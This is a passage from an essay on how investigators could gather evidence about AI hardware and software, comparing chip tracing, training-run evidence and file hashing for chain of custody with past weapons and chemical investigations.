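The methods for tracing objects carry over best to AI. Investigators can trace AI chips as the Libya panel traced howitzers, by comparing ship movements, port receipts, photographs and testimony. Someone who got into a building like the illegal cryptocurrency mine in Libya could photograph the machines and collect one, keeping a written record of everyone who handled it. Satellite images and former employees can help as they did in Syria, and investigators would owe those employees the same protection.

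Finding an AI chip, like finding the wreck of a Kargu-2, is good evidence that the hardware was there, but not of what it was doing. Investigators have to learn that from the software or from someone who used it.

In Douma, inspectors could still find traces of chlorine after two weeks because the gas had reacted with wood and concrete. A training run leaves no such residue, and the main evidence of it is the model's weights, code and logs. The owner can copy these files to another country and erase the originals in an afternoon. An outsider can sample the software only if the owner offers it online, as Clothoff did, or publishes the weights, or if someone leaks or seizes a copy.

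A copied file also needs a chain of custody, because anyone can edit it without leaving visible marks. When investigators receive the file, they can compute and record its hash, a code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash still matches later, that shows nobody has altered the file since they received it. The file could still have been fake when it arrived, so investigators would also have to test it against independent records, as with the leaked Clothoff documents.
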